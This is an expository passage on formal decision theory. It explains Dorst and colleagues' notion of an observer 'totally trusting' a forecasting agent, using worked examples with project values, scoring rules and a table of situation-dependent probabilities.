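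An observer can totally trust the agent on a particular question, and regard it as a better judge than himself, without adopting its forecasts. In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, there are four equally likely kinds of project. The agent recognizes the first kind as good and the fourth as bad. It can't tell the second kind, which is good, from the third, which is bad, and it gives both a 60% chance of being good. The observer thinks half of these uncertain projects are good, so when he hears "60%" he says 50%. If he learns only that the forecast is at least 60%, he says two thirds, because the first kind is now included. If a good project is worth 10, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is 5.5, he expects to make nothing by deciding without the agent, 0.875 per project by letting it decide, and 1.125 by hearing its forecast and then deciding himself.

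Dorst and colleagues prove that an observer totally trusts the agent about a given quantity exactly when he expects its estimates to be more accurate than his own by every proper scoring rule, unless he is sure that the two are the same. Comparing them by a single rule isn't enough. In the example of the 20% prior, the agent's forecasts and the observer's constant forecast of 2 both have an average squared error of 16, because the agent's advantage at prices between 2 and 5 exactly balances its disadvantage between 5 and 8. The observer would score better under a rule that mainly penalized errors in the upper range, and the agent would score better under one that concentrated on the lower range.

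Trusting an agent's probabilities for events also isn't enough to justify trusting its expected values. In another example from Dorst and colleagues, the agent's probabilities depend on which of three possible situations is real. A gamble pays 29 in the first situation and loses money in the other two.

| Real situation | Gamble pays | Observer's probability | Agent's probabilities for the three situations | Agent's expected value |
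|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 17% | 45%, 10%, 45% | 6.9 |
| 2 | −3 | 56% | 15%, 70%, 15% | 0.3 |
| 3 | −13 | 27% | 30%, 10%, 60% | 0.6 |

Whenever the observer learns that the agent's probability for an event is at least some figure, his own probability for that event is then at least that figure too. The same holds for probabilities conditional on other events. Yet the observer values the gamble at −0.26, while the agent would accept it in all three situations. Because the agent always accepts, the observer learns nothing from its acceptance and is better off deciding for himself and refusing.

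The agent here is unsure what its own probabilities are. In the first situation, it gives a 55% chance to being in a situation where they would be different. Human experts can be in this position when they doubt their own judgment, and Dorst and colleagues designed total trust partly to make sense of deferring to them. But a Bayesian agent that calculates its forecasts from an explicit prior normally knows its own probabilities. Total trust in such an agent on *every* question is much more demanding, because the observer must adopt all its probabilities as soon as he learns them. Before that, the two can disagree about which evidence the agent is likely to see, such as how many projects will pass the test, but not about what a project that passes is worth.
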